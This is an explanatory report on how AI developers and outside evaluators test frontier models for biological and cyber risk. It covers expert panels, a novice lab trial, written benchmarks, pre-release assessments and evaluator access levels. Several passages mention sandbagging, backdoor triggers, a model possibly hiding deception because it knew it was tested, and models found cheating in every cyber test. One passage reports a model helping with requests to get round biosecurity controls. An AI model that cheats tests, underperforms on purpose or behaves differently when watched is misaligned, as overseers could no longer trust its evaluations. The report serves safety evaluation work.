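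The judgement soon became harder. Anthropic described its conclusion about the later Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models, and wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The panels for Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version, so Anthropic also had to judge how far their ratings applied to the model it released.

### Amazon's contractors

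Amazon has given much of this work to contractors. In its report on the first Nova models, Amazon (2025) names three groups that tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It chose them partly because they had worked with other AI developers.

A team at Deloitte, formerly the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, asked the model 30 questions about knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team judged each answer for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone with harmful intentions, and asked further questions when an answer looked concerning. It could repeat the 30 questions on another model, while the follow-up questions gave it some freedom to explore.

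Nemesys Insights, which assesses national security risks, covered radiological and nuclear threats. It divided eight specialists with technical and operational knowledge into two teams. Over a six-hour planning cycle, they developed attack plans for two scenarios, one involving radioactive cobalt and the other highly enriched uranium. Asking specialists for whole plans let Nemesys examine how separate pieces of information might fit together, which is difficult to do with isolated questions.

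For chemistry, Amazon worked with the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran automated tests on dangerous and common chemicals. The group also tested by hand whether separate requests about buying and mixing chemicals could be dangerous when combined. Amazon describes all three contractors' methods but not their findings.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in more detail. Nemesys chose 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three specialists then scored each of the model's answers blind, on scales from 0 to 10.

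Nova Premier answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Their average safety score was 4.2, where lower is better. Nemesys concluded that the model often showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

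The test's design makes that conclusion less certain. Amazon's threshold concerns interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon, but the specialists scored the model's answers to a fixed list of questions. A real user could ask the model for whatever was missing. The model also refused or partly avoided the other 42 questions, so the test shows little about how well it could have answered them. A helpful-only version would have given the specialists more to judge.

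In January 2026, Amazon published results from a much larger exercise. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys concluded that the model was below the overall threshold but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by expanding its filters and monitoring. The report does not give the size of the improvement or the number of specialists among the participants, so other researchers cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

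Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI cite SecureBio's work, which shows that they have drawn on specialists' knowledge, but not how many specialists, if any, tried the models.

### How many specialists are enough?

Suppose each specialist on a panel has a 10% chance of noticing a particular hazard in a model. If the specialists work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.9ⁿ. A panel of seven would miss the hazard about 48% of the time, and a panel of 22 about 10% of the time. The developer would need 29 specialists to bring that chance below 5%.

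Real specialists trained in the same field tend to notice the same things, so their findings are not independent. Suppose the panel's training covers half of all hazards. Each member has a 20% chance of noticing any given hazard in that half and no chance of noticing one in the other half. A specialist's average chance of noticing a hazard is still 10%, but the panel does much worse than it would if its members were independent.

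| Panel size | Chance that everyone misses a hazard, if specialists are independent | Chance if half of all hazards are invisible to the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 7 | 48% | 60% |
| 22 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

If the specialists share a blind spot, expanding the panel from 22 to 50 makes almost no difference, because the extra people mostly find hazards others have already reported. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever some hazards are harder to notice than others. The panel will then miss more hazards than the simple calculation predicts, even if the average chance of noticing one is the same.

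Specialists with different training can still miss the same hazards when they all get the same instructions. If the developer's staff leave an area off the priority list, the whole panel may ignore it. In one of the GPT-5 exercises, OpenAI asked testers to get the highest possible scores on ten sets of criteria for biological weapons, which gave them little reason to pursue a hazard that none of the criteria covered. A shared interface has a similar effect, since people with only a chat window are unlikely to find a problem that appears after thousands of automated requests.

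Contact between testers also makes them less independent. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 discussed their work in a shared Slack channel and built on one another's discoveries. That probably helped them develop promising attacks faster, but it may also have drawn them towards the same ideas. A developer could get some of the benefits of both independence and collaboration by having testers explore alone before they share their findings.

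Choosing people with different backgrounds should help more than adding people with similar backgrounds. OpenAI mixed backgrounds to some extent among the same 19 biologists. About half had substantial experience testing its earlier models, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology.

A developer that combines a panel's ratings can overlook a hazard that only one specialist noticed. If six panel members rated a model's uplift at 2 out of 4, and the seventh rated it at 4 after finding something the others had missed, the median would still be 2.

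## How reliable is expert judgement of the danger?

The seven experts who scored ChatGPT Agent had to predict how much it would help a novice, which is hard for people who stopped being novices long ago. A specialist may no longer notice the small decisions that a beginner can get wrong, such as which bottle to take from the shelf or whether the cells under a microscope look healthy. Panels also judge written answers, and even a convincing or correct answer may not lead to a completed experiment, because the user may misread it, ask the wrong follow-up question or contaminate a sample.

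Researchers can check such predictions with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly choose which participants get the model, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language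 models before learning which group they were in.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

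The table compares the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial with the results.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

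Four people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and two more successes among the model users would have reversed it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

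The range is so wide because few people succeeded in either group. Pilot work and expert advice had suggested the tasks would be much easier, and Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants accordingly. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results were somewhat more favourable to the models. The gap in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. That difference was significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several outcomes. Model users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed a warm-up exercise, and for 21 of them,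 a larger share of model users than of other participants reached the step.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after completion rates turned out to be low, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for these users and tasks, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

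The trial also does not show what a determined attacker could do. Participants did not have to obtain equipment, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, and these tasks would make an attack harder. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might become much better at using the models. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

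### What the experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the trial's outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI models to complete the core tasks. Most respondents overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much the models would help them.

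The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. Their median forecasts were 30% without AI models and 40% with them, compared with the superforecasters' 8% and 16%. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating novices who had no model, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are. But the sample included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

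If experts often overestimate what novices can do, a panel may overrate the danger from novices. But an expert who thinks 30% of novices could already do the work may also conclude that a model adds little to the risk. This makes it hard to correct for the mistake by lowering every rating.

### Where the models went wrong

The trial's main result has two possible explanations. The novices may have lacked manual skill, which better advice would not quickly give them. Or the advice may have been bad, in which case a better model could help them more.

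To find out, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND used laboratory notebooks and model conversations from the same trial to reconstruct what participants had done (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at one part of the cloning task that came before work at the bench and could be done entirely on a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

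In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 made the right products, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

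Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that this may partly explain the low uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate of how often novices could do the bench work, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable overall. It also covers only the model users, so it doesn't measure how much the models helped compared with the internet.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made, and handled badly written questions much better. They therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but only a new trial could measure how many more novices would succeed with the better advice.

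Specialists disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, similarly argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

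Hong and colleagues' results partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI models learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks, a skill often thought to require a mentor. But only 12% of them produced the virus, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

### What a written test can show

Developers often compare models with experts on written tests, which avoid some of the guesswork in a panel's ratings. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio reports an expert baseline of 21.6%, while an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%.

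The expert baseline shows that the questions are hard for virologists. A model that scores nearly three times as high can probably answer many practical questions that the average virologist could not. But the 21.6% baseline is not a threshold for danger, because a virologist who scores that low may still run successful experiments every week by consulting colleagues and repeating failed experiments.

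Small changes to a test can make scores hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that do not require images. Experts scored 21.1% on those, close to their score on the full test, but a model that reads text better than images could do much better on the shorter version. SecureBio's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

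A high score does not measure uplift, because scoring a model involves no comparison between people who have it and people who don't. The two can differ widely. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, one of the trial's organisers notes in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Model users in the trial had access to o3, but only 5.2% of them completed the core tasks.

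Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. About 40% of the model users never uploaded an image, although 172 of the questions on the virology test depend on images. Text may also be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping them.

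Some newer tests come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA assembly. Its developers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the plans improve results in the lab, and that scientists usually go back and forth with a model instead of asking once.

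A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three attempts in a real laboratory succeeded, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its work in simulation. In the laboratory, they showed it each error message until the instructions ran. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that a robot could do some of the manual work that novices find difficult.

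### How experts misjudged the pace of progress

Experts overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory and underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

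The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the institute's researchers and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Most participants were therefore wrong by about five years or more.

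The experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also made their models harder to jailbreak and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

It isn't clear how much weight developers should give the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had met the condition, and their respondents' median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still only 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions, but it suggests that experts may find a test score more alarming before a model reaches it than afterwards.

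The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's answers. They may have learned from the evidence, but some may have moved towards the group.

### Why developers still need expert judgement

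A developer that plans to release a model in two weeks cannot wait for a trial. According to METR's post, four people worked full-time on the novice trial for over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, so their results were out of date for the best models. By contrast, SecureBio produced its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, using written tests and its own virologists' assessments.

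The trial cost $1.9 million, a lot for one result, but METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a large study well. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and that another well-known set of biology tests cost $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model at the same time adds little to the total.

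Trials are also much harder to design for some of the gravest threats. It would be difficult to recruit enough teams of specialists to test whether AI helps them design new weapons, and the research itself could be dangerous. A small panel can at least examine the question. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of two experts in pandemic science who asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards open-ended questions to seek ideas for new biological threats. They judged that the model struggled to combine known concepts creatively. OpenAI withheld the details because they could be dangerous, so other specialists cannot check that judgement.

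Somebody also has to decide what a measurement means. OpenAI reported a simulated test of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, but wrote that it had no threshold yet for "concerning uplift". GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability test results into estimates of deaths from attacks by lone individuals. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. Turning a test score into an estimate of deaths takes expert judgement, so better tests alone won't remove the need for it.

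### How ratings, tests and trials can check one another

| Method | What it measures | Time needed | Main weakness | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | How much specialists think the model would help | Days | Specialists may misjudge novices and the pace of progress | Record predictions before a trial and compare them with the result |
| Written tests | How many questions the model answers correctly | Days | No comparison between people with and without the model | See whether higher scores go with more success in trials |
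| Trials | How many more people complete a task with the model | Months to more than a year | Small numbers, older models and users with little practice | Study transcripts and repeat the trial with newer models |

METR's post proposes running a trial with novices about every six months, separate from the release schedule, to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Developers could put more trust in a written test if the novices' success rates rose along with its scores from one trial to the next, but if only the scores rose, the test would be a poor guide to uplift. Experts could help by choosing tasks from the stages that stop most attackers.

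Trials can also help developers write better tests. Rodriguez and colleagues identified a decision that many participants got wrong, and a developer could put the same problem to each new model in a few hours. The test could include the vague questions that novices asked, so it would depend less on an expert's idea of how a beginner thinks.

The METR proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot take back the copies. The developer of such a model would need stronger evidence before release, or would have to interpret its tests and ratings more cautiously.

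Parry and colleagues have already recorded forecasters' predictions for the next trial. After learning the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of model users to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters also said that if 25% of model users succeeded, compared with 5% of people using only the internet, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

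## What do outside testing organisations find before release?

A developer with a few weeks left before a release has no time for a new laboratory trial, but it can turn to an organisation that already has its tests ready. The organisation chooses its own methods, runs the tests with its own staff and draws its own conclusions, whereas with a panel of individual experts, the developer usually picks the people, writes the instructions and combines the scores. OpenAI describes the work of testing organisations as open-ended testing that leads to a claim about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people or undermine oversight, plan laboratory work, and carry out cyberattacks.

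An organisation that runs the same tests on many models can also measure how much the models have changed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. A panel would struggle to make this comparison, because its members bring their own tasks and may not be the same people each time.

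Such comparisons are fair only if developers have not trained their models on the test questions. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest, which would suggest that the other tasks had leaked. SecureBio also forbids developers to train on its tests, withholds the answers to its private ones, and reports only overall scores so that nobody can adjust a model to pass particular tasks.

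Testing organisations still depend on individual expertise, and the main difference is who decides what to ask. SecureBio's virologists question each model by hand as well as running automated tests.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. The finished product has two layers of protection against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers can block an exchange even if the model does not refuse.

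Some versions had both layers. Another had its biological classifiers switched off so that SecureBio could see what the model would refuse without them. A further version, which OpenAI never released, had neither layer.

SecureBio gave the model written tests of biological knowledge, as well as longer tasks to carry out as an agent, such as rebuilding published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. The team also asked a mixture of dangerous and harmless questions to see whether the model refused the right ones. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

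The capability tests showed no large improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. When rebuilding biology tools, the version without safeguards sometimes beat the published results.

The most important finding was that the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in a SecureBio benchmark that asks for help getting round biosecurity controls. Earlier unreleased OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, even with their classifiers off. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio did not consider this a reliable protection, because the user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous original.

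SecureBio included this in the preliminary findings it sent on 30 October, its fifth working day with the model. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the new version refused every request in the benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

Ordinary users would probably never have noticed the fault, because classifiers blocked all the requests in every version with full safeguards. But the classifiers were almost the only barrier to this kind of request. Attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for customers it trusts. An evaluator with access only to the finished product would have recorded 100% refusals and missed the fault.

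It is harder to tell how thorough the repair was, because SecureBio checked it with the same benchmark that had revealed the fault. A model can refuse every request in a test and still agree to similar requests elsewhere. SecureBio's rules against training on its tests make it less likely that OpenAI only taught the model to refuse those particular requests, but testing with new requests would have given stronger evidence.

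The early report also mattered because, if SecureBio had sent its first findings on 13 November, OpenAI would have had to either delay the release or launch a model with a known weakness.

SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filters off throughout. It could therefore measure the model's ability, but not how well the filters and the model's own refusals worked together. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that this later model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, compared with more than 90% for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 99% of the safe questions correctly, so it was not already refusing too much and there was room to make it more cautious.

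### Access, information and time

What an evaluator can find depends on what the developer provides, which Charnock and colleagues divide into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in every 1,000 tries, an evaluator who sends the request 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tries.

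Grey-box access can make this much quicker. An evaluator who can see word probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's words. They must think of the answer first, so the method doesn't replace open-ended exploration. Charnock and colleagues also count some retraining as grey-box access. An evaluator who can retrain the model on their own data may bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden.

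Evaluators with white-box access can read the model's internal activity to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They might also find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. An evaluator would be very unlikely to type the trigger by chance.

A developer can share information about its training data, the way it will set up the released product, its own test results, and its safeguards. For each, it may offer anything from a brief statement to full records. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but complete reports and transcripts would let an evaluator check whether the company's own tests were any good. If a model failed a task in the developer's tests, the transcripts might show that it lacked the ability or that a tool had broken.

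Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators who have three weeks or less with a model can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and don't have time to repeat the ones that go wrong. With longer access, they can design new tests for that model.

The paper combines these three aspects into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

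| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Some grey-box access, such as word probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's data | White-box |
| Information | Outline of training topics, instructions built into the product, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Detailed description of the developer's tests and settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
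| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might be suitable | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

The SecureBio assessment is closest to Level 1. SecureBio had versions of the model with and without safeguards, and its tests needed only the model's answers and actions, not its internals. However, it had only about 15 working days between first access and its final report, five fewer than the minimum for any level. It had the updated versions for about a week.

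Level 1 may have been deep enough for biology, since SecureBio found no large increase in ability there. But nobody knows how large an increase is until someone measures it, so a developer choosing a level on this basis would have to rely on its own early tests to decide how closely outsiders may look.

Some evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (elsewhere in the paper, they say one week). Apollo was concerned that the model might have shown low rates of deception partly because it knew it was being tested. Evaluators can investigate this by building less recognisable tests or examining the model's internal activity, but they can't do much of either in a few days.

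### What the EU Code expects

The minimum of 20 working days comes from the EU Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret Appendix 3.4 to mean that this period is appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. The company must also give evaluators information such as its training data and past test results, where appropriate. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluators must assess how well the safeguards work, including when someone tries to defeat them.

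Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it started looking early and still couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

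The second exemption may matter a good deal, since few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level. A small developer would find it easier to justify using the exemption than a developer that already works with several evaluators.

The Code leaves the meaning of "appropriate" access fairly open. It can mean accepted best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. A test of 15 working days is not automatically a breach, because the 20-day figure applies to "most" cases. But it suggests that even a productive assessment can be shorter than the Code normally expects.

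### Reviewing the developer's own experiments

Outsiders cannot always run the most important test themselves. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI needed to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could download a copy and retrain it to remove its refusals and improve its dangerous abilities.

OpenAI did the retraining itself to see whether a malicious version of the model could reach the "High" level of its safety framework in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the expertise and computing infrastructure this took, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the work rather than repeat it. It calls this a methodology review.

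Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of its test runs and details of how it had retrained the models. The reviewers sent back structured recommendations on the retraining and the tests. OpenAI says these led it to change the final retraining process. Its research paper and the models' system card list the recommendations it adopted, and OpenAI gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

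When a developer has to publish its reasons for refusing each suggestion, other specialists can judge whether those reasons are convincing. Without this requirement, the developer could easily thank its reviewers and ignore the suggestions that would be expensive or awkward to follow.

Still, reviewers who cannot run the experiment have to take some things on trust. They may notice that a test is too easy, or that the attacker in the threat model has unrealistically little money. They are less likely to notice an error in how the company ran its tests unless it shows in the records, and they cannot tell what a different method of retraining would have produced. A methodology review is therefore a poor substitute for independent testing when outsiders can run the tests themselves.

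Reviewers and independent evaluators could also work together. A small organisation could review the developer's large experiment, then run a few cheap tests of its own on the retrained model. If the results differed, the developer and the organisation would know where to look more closely.

### Government testers

Government institutes also test frontier models with their own methods. The UK and the US have both built programmes to do this, but in 2026 they differed in how much they told the public.

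In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

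Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation behind these figures had no security team to respond to the attack and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The test is good evidence that the model can find its way through a well-designed network without human help, but it does not show that a member of the public could use the released product to do the same to a real company.

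The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains.

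Outsiders have seen few of CAISI's findings on American models. In June the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), but in July CAISI published results on Chinese models.

One of these was Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and the British institute tested it together and found that it trailed the leading US models in cyber ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had initial access. It never achieved the most complete type of exploit in the tests, while the leading US models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

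The assessment of Kimi K3 was unusual because it came before the model's planned release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to make it available for download later that month. For a model of this kind, the download date matters more than the launch date because the developer can't take back copies once people have downloaded them. By comparison, CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, 22 days after it became available for download.

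Since the summer, it has become harder to judge how the US tests work. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and it later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

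By November the centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre's tests may still be helping developers privately, but other specialists cannot check its methods or tell whether a company changed anything as a result.

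### The dispute over depth and time

Many researchers who study outside testing want evaluators to have deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make an early and detailed case for this in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. A model may behave differently in settings the evaluator never tried, and its internal activity might reveal a dangerous ability that no request has yet brought out. They also cite precedents from other industries. EU law already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and data, and outside assessors often review the algorithms in high-risk medical devices.

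The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which researchers with full access to such models found harmful behaviour that they had missed when questioning the models. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, so the benefits for closed models are plausible but unproven. Tlaie is an author of both papers, so the papers' agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

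The evidence is better for giving evaluators model versions without safeguards, because SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that way. OpenAI could provide this access fairly easily, because it only had to switch off the classifiers.

More time would help evaluators even if they never examined the model's internals. AISI, the UK institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so evaluators have to read records of what a model did before trusting its score. The institute has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power. A hurried test that allows little computing power could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

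Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a classifier has information that attackers would want. Some evaluators also work for several competing companies and could accidentally pass on knowledge.

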